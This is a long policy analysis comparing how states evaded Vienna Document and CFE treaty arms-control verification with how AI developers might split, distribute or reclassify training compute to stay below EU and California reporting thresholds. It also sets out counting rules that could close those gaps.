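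The quota ran out even faster in 2015. Ukraine, Turkey and the Netherlands each inspected parts of the Rostov region, next to the war zone. Caucasian Knot (2015) dates an inspection there to 9–12 February. According to a Russian official quoted in Interfax's *Dutch inspectors find no military activity near Russian-Ukrainian border* (2015), the Dutch chose largely the same area that the Ukrainians had visited a week earlier. A repeat visit can show whether anything has changed, but the Dutch one used up the quota, so no state had a right to inspect Russia for the rest of the year.

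A state's allies could also use up its inspection quota on purpose. No state has to accept more than one inspection a year from the same country, so a single ally couldn't do this, but three together could. If Belarus, Armenia and Kazakhstan each inspected an area of Russia with little military activity in January, Russia would have met its obligations for the year by February. No public source seems to document a case of this. Records from 2014 and 2015 suggest that Russia had little need for such help, because its worried neighbours used up the quota themselves.

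A host may accept more visits than it must. Ukraine accepted 17 inspections between March and December 2014, by Anthony's count, while Russia received six inspections and evaluation visits in the whole year. Daniel Baer, the American ambassador to the OSCE (the 57-state security organisation that oversees the Vienna Document), urged Russia to accept extra inspections. In his *Statement on Russia's Unusual Military Activity Along the Ukrainian Border* (2014), he also proposed amending the document so that inspections would remain available in a crisis. Keeping inspections in reserve would have mattered more in 2014 than a somewhat larger quota, which anxious governments could also have used up by April.

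### What the inspectors could establish in 2014

On 23 March 2014, Anatoly Antonov, Russia's deputy defence minister, announced that foreign inspectors had unanimously found no undeclared military activity that threatened Russia's neighbours. TASS's *Foreign inspectors find no undeclared military activity in Russia threatening neighbours* reports that he counted eight visiting teams in a month, seven of them interested in the border regions. Eight is more than the Vienna Document's quotas allowed, so he was probably including visits under other agreements.

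Antonov was summarising other people's findings in his own favour, but inspectors could have reported something close to what he claimed even with tens of thousands of soldiers near the border. In May, Ukraine's delegation to the OSCE put Russian strength at 18,000 troops within 50 kilometres of the border and another 20,000 within 200 kilometres (*Statement by the Delegation of Ukraine at the 753-d FSC plenary meeting*, 2014). Divided among five commands, those 38,000 troops would come to 7,600 each, below the notification threshold of 9,000. Inspectors might have seen all of them and still been unable to identify an activity that Russia should have announced.

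Schmidt writes in *The Link between Conventional Arms Control and Crisis Management* that many countries commonly put large units under separate commands. Russia maintained that its forces near the border required no notice. Baer disagreed in *Military Activities of Russia on the Border with Ukraine* (2014), saying the troops and weapons clearly exceeded the thresholds, but he acknowledged that some of his listeners weren't persuaded. The inspections had not settled the question even among governments that wanted Russia to pull back.

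The inspections did settle some smaller questions. According to Schmidt, they indicated that the major Russian manoeuvres held at the same time outside the conflict area were not directed against other countries. This was useful for countries such as Latvia or Finland to know, though it did not help Ukraine.

Inspectors could not enter Crimea at all. In March, thirty states sent officers to Ukraine at its invitation, but armed men repeatedly stopped them at Crimea's boundary. Schmidt notes that the refusal was itself a warning. In late April, separatists in eastern Ukraine seized a German-led team of eight inspectors and their four Ukrainian escorts and held them for about a week, which ended regular inspections in separatist-controlled territory. Schmidt thinks the separatists feared that inspectors would gather intelligence on their forces.

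Ukraine later complained about restricted areas too. Its defence ministry said that Russia had kept Ukrainian inspectors away from artillery positions during a visit to the Rostov region, Ukrainian News Agency reported. A Ukrainian officer told UNIAN that Russia had closed a strip 25 kilometres wide along the border there, even to observation from the air. Both accounts come from one side of a war, but if the second is accurate, the closure is hard to reconcile with the rule on keeping restricted areas small, because a strip that wide could hold a great many troops. The defence ministry also pointed out that the Vienna Document provides no sanctions for a breach.

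Russia, for its part, complained that other states were inspecting Ukraine to show political support, not because they doubted its compliance. It was largely right about the motive. Schmidt writes that Western countries used inspections early in the crisis as a political means of supporting Ukraine's sovereignty, and Ukraine's delegation itself called the missions "a sign of solidarity and moral support". This gave Russia an argument for dismissing the inspectors' observations, though it didn't make them false.

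### Demanding an explanation

The Vienna Document offers a second route that isn't limited by a quota. Any state worried about another state's "unusual and unscheduled" military activity can demand an explanation, and the other state must reply within 48 hours. If the first state isn't satisfied with the reply, it can call a meeting, which must take place within another 48 hours. This procedure doesn't depend on the thresholds for exercises, so a state can't properly answer that its troop numbers fall below them.

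Austria and Italy first used the procedure in 1991, when Yugoslavia moved forces into Slovenia near their borders. Yugoslavia treated the fighting as a domestic matter and told them little. States had used the procedure seven times by the 2008 war in Georgia, and Schmidt judges that most of the answers did not satisfy the states that asked.

In the spring of 2014 the United States, Ukraine, Canada and Estonia asked Russia about the purpose and likely duration of its troop activity near Ukraine, the size and composition of the force, and the units it came from. Russia answered the first requests in part, then stayed away from all three meetings in April. It called the Canadian and Estonian request "immoral" and "groundless", and later argued that its replies had been as detailed as the questions deserved. It also declined to host a voluntary visit. Baer objected that the text gives a state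 no right to stay away from such a meeting.

Western governments had set a poor example. When Belarus and Russia invoked the same procedure in 1999 over NATO's preparations for the Kosovo war, the United States argued that complying would endanger its operations, according to Anthony. NATO countries still admitted Russian and Belarusian inspectors that year, so the two cases are not equal, but Anthony finds that Russia's conduct in 2014 broadly matched the Western response in 1999. Russian officials have long complained that these measures fail once a crisis begins, and this record gives that complaint some support.

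Ukraine tried again in April 2021, when Russian forces gathered near its border and in Crimea. Russia denied that it owed an explanation and reportedly missed the meeting. It did let Swiss inspectors into the Voronezh and Belgorod regions in May. By then it had ordered some of its forces to pull back, so the Swiss may have seen much less than they would have in early April. Outsiders can't tell, because the inspectors' report remains restricted to OSCE states, as Davis notes in *The Russia–Ukraine War and conventional arms control in Europe*.

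Davis also traces the last round of requests, in February 2022:

- On 9 February, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania asked Belarus about Allied Resolve, the joint exercise with Russia. Belarus replied that the exercise was below the threshold.
- On 11 February, Ukraine asked Russia about its forces near the border and in Crimea. The 48 hours passed without a reply.
- On 15 and 18 February, OSCE states met to discuss Ukraine's request. Russia attended neither meeting.
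- On 24 February, Russia attacked. It had roughly 190,000 troops around Ukraine.

Belarus had answered a question about unusual activity by citing a threshold that applies to announced exercises. But on 14 February, ten days before the invasion, it agreed with Ukraine that each would let the other observe its exercises. Davis credits the Vienna Document with drawing attention to the build-up, though it could not stop the attack. By then, however, anyone could see the troops in commercial satellite pictures. The procedure added a formal record that Ukraine had asked and that Russia had not answered.

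### Refusing because of Covid-19

A state that cannot host an inspection because of *force majeure*, an event outside its control, may turn the inspectors away. The cancelled visit doesn't count towards the quota, so the inspecting state can ask again later. This rule is sensible for floods and epidemics, but it is also the easiest to abuse, since the host initially decides whether it applies and an inspection a month late may be useless.

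In January 2022, Russia cited Covid-19 to refuse an inspection by Latvia while it was moving troops west. The inspectors were to visit parts of the Bryansk and Smolensk regions, which border Belarus. Many states had stopped hosting inspections since 2020 for the same reason, according to the Arms Control Association, but Russia had received the Swiss eight months earlier, during the pandemic. Latvia's defence ministry replied, in a statement quoted by Rosa-Hernández, that the virus had not kept Russia from "massive enlisting and military manoeuvre" at the same time. Russia then stopped accepting any inspections or evaluation visits, again citing Covid-19.

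A rule-drafter could narrow this exception with little downside by requiring the host to suspend its own manoeuvres in any area it declares too dangerous for four inspectors. Under that rule, Russia would have had to either give up the excuse or halt the build-up.

### Moving tanks out of the count

The Vienna Document restricts military secrecy more than military forces. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 states signed on 19 November 1990, capped military equipment. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could each keep 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. They had to destroy most of the surplus or convert it to other uses, and inspectors checked the declared holdings and the destruction. Unlike the Vienna Document, the treaty was legally binding.

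The treaty's limits applied only west of the Urals. Before signing it, the Soviet Union moved roughly 57,000 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces east of the mountains, which broke no rule. Inspectors could have counted every tank in Europe correctly and found no violation. Western governments objected that the equipment had escaped destruction and could return by rail.

The other dispute began just after the treaty was signed. The Soviet Union had transferred army divisions to its coastal defence forces without moving their tanks, and it claimed that the caps did not cover equipment belonging to these forces or to its naval infantry (marines). The claim covered 3,738 items: 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. Soviet negotiators argued that the states had agreed to leave naval forces out of the talks. The other signatories replied that the treaty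 covered equipment on land throughout the area, apart from a short list of exceptions that did not include coastal defence or naval infantry.

The disputed tanks equalled less than five per cent of the Warsaw Pact's allowance. But if the argument had succeeded, any signatory could have moved more divisions to its navy. NATO governments delayed ratification until the Soviet Union conceded.

The Soviet Union settled both disputes on 14 June 1991. It made a legally binding commitment to count the 3,738 items in its naval infantry and coastal defence forces within its limits, and to make matching cuts. It gave only a political pledge on the equipment beyond the Urals, promising to destroy or convert 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured combat vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces by the end of 1995. These 14,500 items were about a quarter of the equipment it had moved there.

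The difference arose because the other signatories could show that the treaty already covered tanks in coastal defence divisions. They had no such argument about tanks in Siberia, so they had to bargain. Delaying ratification gave them leverage in both cases, but a state that discovers a gap only after ratifying no longer has that leverage.

### The end of inspections and data exchange

Visits were routine between 1992 and 2012, when states carried out an average of 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits a year, according to Akarinohon's *Vienna Document*, an online encyclopedia entry. Russia also used its rights, inspecting NATO countries before the Kosovo war. In April 2015, when relations were already very bad, it secured a place for its inspectors at Joint Warrior, an exercise off Scotland. In 2000, during its second war in Chechnya, it invited inspectors to Grozny under military protection.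 The averages reflect compliance with the procedure and don't measure how often inspections caught anything. But an officer who has visited the same garrisons for years is more likely to notice when one is empty, and governments with nothing to hide had an easy way to prove it.

The 1990 treaty failed first. Russia suspended its participation in 2007, citing American plans for bases in Bulgaria and Romania, and stopped taking part entirely in 2015. As a result, in 2014 states could use the treaty to inspect Ukraine but not Russia. An updated version would have allowed another 30 inspections a year on Russian territory, by Schmidt's account, compared with the Vienna Document's three, but it never entered into force.

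Russia then refused to supply information on its forces for the 2023 Vienna Document data exchange. In a letter obtained by *Arms Control Today*, Gavrilov, the head of its delegation in Vienna, wrote that the Czech Republic had suspended its commitments towards Russia, that Ukraine had announced it would not take part in the exchange, and that any Russian data would "for sure end up in the hands of" both. *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (Rosa Hernández, 2023) reports that Ukraine did submit its data, though late. By February 2023, 50 states had reported on time and four had reported late. Russia was the only new absentee, since Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had sent nothing for years.

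Shoigu, the defence minister, had given a broader reason the previous August. He said that without trust, verification becomes "a source of intelligence information". In a sense it always was, since each side accepted the other's inspectors in return for sending its own. His remark applies better to wartime, when an accurate list of units and bases can help an enemy choose targets. Ukraine seems to have reasoned the same way. Its submission at the end of 2014 mostly repeated the previous year's figures, and Schmidt suggests that it may have wanted to hide its real strength from Russia and the separatists. But Russia had started the war that it now gave as a reason for secrecy.

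Russia's withdrawal from the 1990 treaty took effect on 7 November 2023. The same day, the NATO members that belonged to the treaty announced that they would suspend it too, because they saw no sense in observing limits that no longer bound Russia. The Vienna Document remains formally in force. Russia has not renounced it and still expects others to comply with it. Its delegation to the OSCE complained that in 2025 Czechia and Ukraine had not sent it their calendars of military activities for the coming year, and that France, Greece, Ireland, Slovakia and Bosnia and Herzegovina had sent theirs late.

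## Can a training run be split so that no part must be reported?

Russia could present one large exercise as several because the Vienna Document adds troops together only when they serve under a single command. A law with a compute threshold must likewise define which pieces of work to add together. If it counts each training run separately, a developer can train a model of any size without giving notice by dividing the work into small enough runs.

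A developer can run the pieces of a split training run one after another or at several sites at the same time. Either way, it can spread them over different cloud providers or legally separate companies. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call splitting in sequence the most straightforward and economically feasible form of compute structuring, because the technical work stays almost the same and only the logistics change.

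### One model in four stages

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the European threshold of 10^25. It divides the work into four equal stages:

4 × (4 × 10^24) = 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP

At the end of each stage, the company saves the model's parameters, and the next stage loads them and continues training. Each stage uses less than half of the threshold amount. The company loses almost nothing by stopping, because training proceeds in small steps and developers regularly save the parameters in case a machine breaks down.

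The simplest rule counts each run on its own. Under this rule, the company would have to report 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP of unbroken training, but none of the four stages. The rule also needs a definition of a run, because large runs often stop and restart. Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, or about one every three hours (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). If each restart counted as a new run, even that model would have consisted of hundreds of runs, all far too small to report. The rule would also catch some harmless work, mostly large runs that fail. A company that abandoned a bad model after 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have to report it even though nobody would ever use it.

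A count per *model lineage* adds up all the training behind a model, including the training of any earlier model or saved state that the developer started from. In the example, the total reaches 8 × 10^24 FLOP after two stages and passes the threshold halfway through the third, whichever cloud providers the company used. Both the AI Act and California's law would add the stages together, so a company could not lower its total by pausing between them.

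A lineage rule is harder to apply fairly when one company builds on another's model. In August 2026 the research organisation Open Athena began training a large language model with 23 billion active parameters as part of its Marin project. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) gives a target of 18 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Another company that built on the finished model would inherit that total and have to notify the European Commission after only 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP of its own training. Llama 3.1 405B is already over the threshold, so under a strict lineage rule even a student who fine-tuned it for an afternoon would have to give notice.

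A drafter could exempt the student by ignoring anyone who adds less than a set share of the model's previous compute. But a company could exploit this exemption by making many additions that each fall just below that share. Counting all of a company's and its affiliates' additions to a lineage together would close this gap. Companies also need to know how much compute went into the models they build on. Open Athena publishes these numbers, but many developers don't, so the rule should require anyone who passes on a model to pass on its compute total as well.

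A model can also have several parents. Seferis and Fist mention that a developer might train parts of a model separately and combine them with a final round of fine-tuning, though nobody knows whether this works for the largest models. If the law traced a model back through only one parent, the total would omit the compute spent on the others.

### Companies with the same owner

A count per corporate group adds up the training done by all companies under common control, whichever models they train. If four sister companies each ran one stage of the example, the group's total would be 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the group would have to give notice. An authority could establish this from ownership records even if the companies hid that they had trained the same model in succession.

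Developers could also hide behind shell companies, as Egan and Heim (2023) warn in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They point to a test in a US Treasury rule for identifying the people who exercise substantial control over a company or own at least 25 per cent of it. If the same person met this test for all four companies, the law could treat the companies as one developer.

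The drawback is that a group count also includes work unrelated to any single powerful model. A large company might train separate models for speech, weather forecasts, proteins and customer service, at 4 × 10^24 FLOP each, and would have to give notice although none of them came near the threshold. A company with only one model could have the same problem, because Egan and Heim estimate that the compute a developer uses, including trial runs and revisions, may be two to four times what goes into training the model itself. At the upper end, a developer with a single model of 4 × 10^24 FLOP would use 1.6 × 10^25, as much as the company with the four-stage plan. A group count also needs a time limit, or every active company would eventually cross the threshold.

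Including a group's partners broadens the count further. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists both Amazon and Google as partners of Anthropic, so a careless partnership clause would put these two competitors in the same group and require them to count their training plans together. It would be more sensible to count a partner's compute only when it contributes to the same model.

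The three rules give different answers for the same four pieces of work:

| Four pieces of 4 × 10^24 FLOP each | Count per run | Count per model lineage | Count per corporate group and partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company trains one model in four stages | No notice | Notice | Notice |
| Four companies with the same owner each train one stage | No notice | Notice | Notice |
| Four sites train copies of one model and merge them | Notice only if the law treats the sites as one run | Notice if every copy counts | Notice if the sites belong to the group or its partners |
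| Four unconnected companies each build on the last one's published model | No notice | Notice from the third company | No notice |
| One company trains four unrelated models | No notice | No notice | Notice |

The lineage count is the better basis for a notification rule because the regulator cares about how much training a single model has had. The ownership test is still useful for deciding which companies' additions should be counted together and who has to file the notice.

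Cloud providers could supply some of the evidence. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers record how fast a customer's chips can work as well as how much computing the customer has done. In the example, a customer that completes a stage in one month is working fast enough to pass 10^25 FLOP in two and a half months. The provider could ask about the customer's plans during the first stage, even if the contract covers only that stage. This safeguard is weaker where the provider and the developer are close partners or the same company, since both gain from rapid progress and have an unusually strong incentive to agree on a false report.

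### Why parallel splitting seemed impractical

Training a model in four stages takes at least as long as training it without a break, and each stage still needs a large cluster. A developer that cannot get a large cluster, or does not want to be seen using one, might prefer to train at several smaller sites at once. The usual method is data parallelism, in which each site trains a complete copy of the model on different data and the sites then combine their updates to keep the copies identical.

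In ordinary training, the copies exchange corrections after every step. Chips in one data centre can do this over special cables, but the internet is far too slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works this out for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and took about 235,000 steps to train. Over a typical home connection, sending and receiving one full set of corrections would take about eight days:

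235,000 steps × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years

Egan and Heim therefore expected developers to keep to single large clusters. Heim and colleagues added that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold is just above existing models, a developer would need more than ten cloud providers to keep every share below it. Few providers can supply that much computing. This is still a good argument for the most powerful models, but it is much weaker for models slightly above a threshold that has stayed the same for years. Two providers would be enough for the model in the example.

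Others expected the technical obstacle to shrink. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an autumn 2024 essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued that evaders could use a published threshold for identity checks at data centres to work out exactly how small to make the pieces. The essay left open whether training across different companies' data centres would ever work, but noted that almost everyone in AI research had a reason to want it. Large companies could draw power from several places, and universities could pool their few hundred chips.

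### What low-communication training changed

Low-communication training lets each site work alone for many steps before it exchanges anything. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that such methods often reduce synchronisation by a factor of up to 500. That alone would still leave ten of the 5,000 years in Epoch AI's example, so developers also compress what they send. The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which lowers quality somewhat, but the method makes slow connections usable.

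Kryś and colleagues conclude that parallel structuring has become much more feasible, though they are uncertain how likely anyone is to try it. They also distinguish two kinds of project that call for different rules. In one, which they call distributed training, a company coordinates several of its own data centres. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 this way, and more companies will probably do the same because it is difficult to get enough electricity in one place. A law that treated the use of several sites as a sign of evasion would mostly catch companies like these.

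In decentralised training, volunteers or paid participants contribute their own chips over the internet. The largest completed run of this kind seems to be Covenant-72B. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how participants trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. They exchanged updates only once every 30 steps and compressed them to less than a hundredth of their original size. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) puts the number of participants at about 20. The run used

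6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about a twentieth of the European threshold and a two-hundredth of California's.

Covenant-72B does roughly as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in conventional data centres on almost twice as many tokens. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent and Llama 2 scored 65.6. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, Covenant-72B scored 80.6 and Llama 2 scored 84.3. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, because the models learned from different data. Better data could have offset a loss in performance from the training method, and only an otherwise identical run in one data centre would show whether it did. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and Import AI says Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but seems a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

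Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, reports on a later project that trained a larger model, with 100 billion parameters, across the internet at about 65 per cent of the speed of an equivalent data centre. The developers stopped the run because of its cost after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens. It had used 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a seven-hundredth of what Covenant-72B used. The run shows that the system works at that size, but not how good a fully trained model would be.

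In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used by projects of this kind had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. It estimated that the largest projects still used about a thousandth as much compute as those models, and thought they were unlikely to catch up this decade. But they could reach the European threshold sooner. Epoch AI calculated that a network matching the peak speed of Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

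A law would then have to say who gives notice. No participant in Covenant-72B could have controlled the total, and people joined and left freely. But the organisers had set a target number of tokens, and when fewer participants turned up than expected, they extended the schedule to reach it. So they had a good idea of the total in advance, even though they didn't know who would supply it. A drafter could place the duty on whoever sets the target and coordinates the updates, and count every participant's work towards the total. This rule would not cover a network with no coordinator. Some projects aim to build one, but Kryś and colleagues found that none had fully succeeded by 2025.

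Even with this trend, a notification rule needs only enough monitoring to make failing to report risky, because it relies on developers to report. Some critics think the trend defeats any attempt to govern computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites one of them, Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would take total control of distributed computing infrastructure, which is more than a notification rule requires.

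### Training on small, unregistered clusters

Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, simulated this kind of evasion and found that a developer using only small, unregistered clusters could exceed every existing compute threshold, but at a large extra cost.

The simulation goes far beyond anything that developers have demonstrated. Its main efficiency formulas come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and at most 16 billion parameters. Rahman extends them to models 10 to 300 times as large and to as many as 250 times the number of copies, and acknowledges substantial uncertainty about the exact values above 10^26 FLOP. The simulation also assumes that the developer has more fresh training text than anyone has assembled from the open web, and may train for up to two years. Covenant-72B matched or exceeded several of the simulation's assumptions, but it used about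 1/200 of the compute of a run at California's threshold.

The resulting models would also be much weaker than their compute suggests. Rahman estimates that a run of 10^26 FLOP would produce a model only as good as one trained with about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in a single data centre at a well-chosen model size. The 10^26 figure already excludes losses from slow communication, and the chips would actually perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations. Much of the remaining waste arises because a small site has only enough memory for a small model, which improves very little with more data beyond a certain point.

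Under the present laws, developers have almost no reason to split a run across small clusters. In the simulation, a run of 10^25 FLOP yields only about 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP of useful compute, and any company can train an equally good model in an ordinary data centre without notifying the Commission. California's duties likewise don't apply to a conventional run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer with enough money could still use small clusters to match a model trained above the European threshold, but it would be cheaper to use an ordinary data centre and not report the run. Small clusters make more sense for evading stricter rules, such as a proposed treaty that would ban much smaller runs and require much smaller clusters to be registered.

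Rahman argues that the estimate of useful compute may be too low because developers often train a smaller model for longer to make it cheaper to run afterwards, and because the methods may improve. These points narrow the gap somewhat, but a developer would be unlikely to train a model on dozens of times the ideal amount of data.

### Registering clusters by memory as well as speed

Executive Order 14110 used speed to decide which clusters companies had to report, and the proposed treaty does the same. But some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a cluster can stay below a limit on speed and still hold a fairly large model. Rahman therefore proposes adding a memory limit, so that owners would have to register any cluster that exceeds the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips in either speed or memory (1,280 gigabytes).

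An evader would then have to train a smaller model, which wastes more compute, or divide one model between several sites, which requires more communication. Rahman estimates that this would raise the cost of an illicit model at 10^25 FLOP by about 50 per cent, though this estimate has the same uncertainties because it comes from the same simulation. Distributed training at that scale already costs about three times as much as training in one place, and a developer willing to pay that might well pay another 50 per cent.

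The memory limit's larger effect may be to make the project harder to keep secret. Rahman expects the limit to require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. Each site needs equipment, premises and maintenance, and anyone who works at one could report the project.

Rahman expects the limit to burden few other people, because research workstations and servers with 640 gigabytes of memory would fall well below it. But newer servers can exceed it. Each participant in Covenant-72B had at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. A server with eight B200s has more than 1,400 gigabytes of memory and is slightly faster than 16 H100s, so a university department with one such server would have to register it. Raising the limits would exempt the department, but it would also let an evader fit a larger model at each site.

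## Can computing work be reclassified so that it does not count?

An aggregation rule adds up only the work that the law treats as training. Much of the computing behind a model now takes place outside the main training run, so AI developers can choose what to count, often for honest reasons. A developer can describe some of this work as research, some as data preparation and some as another company's training. Russia's General Staff once made a similar choice when it defended a low troop figure by counting only the soldiers in live firing.

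### One model, five totals

Suppose a company trains a large model, keeps it unreleased and uses it as the teacher for a second model that it plans to sell. The computing behind the second model might add up like this:

| Work | Compute (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7 × 10^24 | 7 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 |
| Generating training data with the teacher | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^25 |
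| Training versions that the company then abandoned | 2 × 10^24 | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| Training the teacher | 3 × 10^25 | 4.25 × 10^25 |

The company could report any of the five totals without inventing a number. The largest is six times the smallest, and the European threshold of 10^25 lies between the second and the third. So the company's duty to notify depends on whether the law counts the generated data.

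These choices mattered less when the EU drafted the AI Act. Pre-training then accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now rely heavily on distillation, on synthetic data (training data that a model has generated) and on extra training in reasoning. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of the compute for its reasoning model R1 after pre-training. They recommend counting all computation that directly updates a released model's parameters, with a few specific exclusions. They also warn that any definition gives developers a reason to design their training around it.

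### What the Commission and the industry count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the most detailed official counting rules. A provider checking a model against the 10^25 threshold must generally count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

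The industry's alternative is *Measuring Training Compute*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. It is shorter and leaves out more. California's SB 53 has only a short list of work that counts.

| Work | Commission guidelines | SB 53 | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning by the developer | Yes | Yes | Yes, by implication |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, except training separate reward models | Yes | Not mentioned |
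| Generating synthetic data | Yes, unless the data are public | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher for distillation | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Failed or discarded versions | Not if only people learnt from them | Not mentioned | No |
| Training of another developer's model that the company builds on | Yes | Probably, as the original run | Yes, if the company combines models and trains them further |
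| Computing when people use the model | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Where SB 53 has no express rule, a developer could argue that its computing work is not training. The state could resolve much of this ambiguity in its yearly reviews of the definitions.

The Commission's rule on synthetic data also counts the compute used to generate data that the provider threw away. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten. A company can usually find out how much compute it used to generate data. It may not always be able to trace which of that data ended up in the final training mix, which is a good reason to accept estimates.

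The exception for public data is harder to defend. The Commission's reason is that public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. This makes sense for a company that unknowingly collects model-written text from the internet, but not for one that generated the data itself and knows where they came from. Yet on a literal reading, the company in the example could bring its total back down to 8 × 10^24 by publishing its dataset. A drafter could limit the exception to data from unrelated parties.

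For distillation, the provider counts the compute the teacher uses to produce private training data but not the compute used to train the teacher. The company in the example therefore leaves out 3 × 10^25 FLOP, by far the largest item. A reasonable argument for this exclusion is that one teacher can serve dozens of students, including small models that run on a phone, and counting its training each time would put them all above the threshold. But the total is then a poor indicator of how capable a distilled model is.

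The two sets of guidance differ most on discarded versions. The Frontier Model Forum leaves them out because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. The European Commission excludes compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research. If a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the best, the Forum's rule excludes the other nine. The Commission's position is less clear, because picking the best of ten versions resembles picking the best ten of 100 samples, and the Commission counts the rejected samples. Its wording also leaves a gap for automated research, where an AI system runs the experiments and adjusts the training method itself without a human learning the lessons.

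Counting every failed experiment would inflate the totals of companies that do a lot of research and give regulators little information about the finished model. A more sensible rule would count only versions that were candidates for release or whose parameters or outputs went into the final model.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program or a second model (the reward model) scores them, and the developer adjusts the first model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Producing the answers can take a large share of the compute and should count under the Commission's general rule. Training the reward model does not count, and the guidelines do not specify whether running it to score answers does.

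Some exclusions are sound and uncontroversial. The Commission leaves out safety testing because it does not improve the model's capabilities, and counting it would discourage companies from testing. Both bodies leave out recomputation, which means repeating intermediate calculations to save memory. Both also count every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision, so a developer can't lower its total by switching to less precise arithmetic.

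The Forum has a further rule that suits evaluation better than notification. If several variants of the same base model exceed a threshold, the developer reports only the best one in a fixed period, such as six months, and may decide for itself which is best. The Forum argues that assessing every variant would be extremely expensive and add little information. That is probably true of a full assessment, but a notice could just list the variants. A regulator may also worry more about a variant that isn't the best on a general test, such as one with extra training in virology.

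### A 30 per cent margin of error

Providers may use any estimation method if they judge the result to be accurate within 30 per cent. The Commission allows this because precise figures can be hard to obtain, especially before training has finished. The Forum accepts approximations only if together they change the total by less than 5 per cent, the same figure the Commission had proposed in its draft.

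A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may therefore have used up to 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold:

8 × 10^24 × 1.3 = 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP

The same is true of any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25. Providers must document their assumptions and the uncertainty, which helps an investigator later but does not trigger a notice. A rule could instead require notice whenever the upper end of the estimate exceeds the threshold. This would add some paperwork, because it would also cover a few models that are actually below the threshold.

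The counting rules appear not to have changed since July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two publication dates for guidelines on general-purpose models, 28 April 2026 and 18 July 2026, but it describes the same basic criterion. The second date may be a mistake for 18 July 2025, the date on the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

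### Getting the same model with less training

A developer can follow the counting rules and still reduce its total by choosing methods that need less training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four such methods: fine-tuning, reusing earlier models, expanding a smaller model, and using extra computing when people use the model. The paper predates the Commission's guidelines, and its US proposals concern the revoked Executive Order 14110.

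They worried that the executive order did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted, but they did not want regulators to track every small adjustment. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 per cent as much as pre-training, and by the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

Pistillo and Villalobos therefore looked for the smallest amount of extra training that reliably makes a model better in general. Published experiments suggest that a model's loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.15. Loss also varies by about 1 per cent by chance, so they require a fall of 2 per cent before they treat an improvement as real. The compute needed for this is

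0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original, or 14.4 per cent more. They round this up to 15 per cent and propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds that share, whether in one step or several. This test works for general ability but can miss a large gain in one field. They themselves cite research in which extra training worth 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original greatly improved a model's performance on particular tasks. The EU and California both count a developer's own fine-tuning from the first operation, so neither needs the 15 per cent rule for a single developer.

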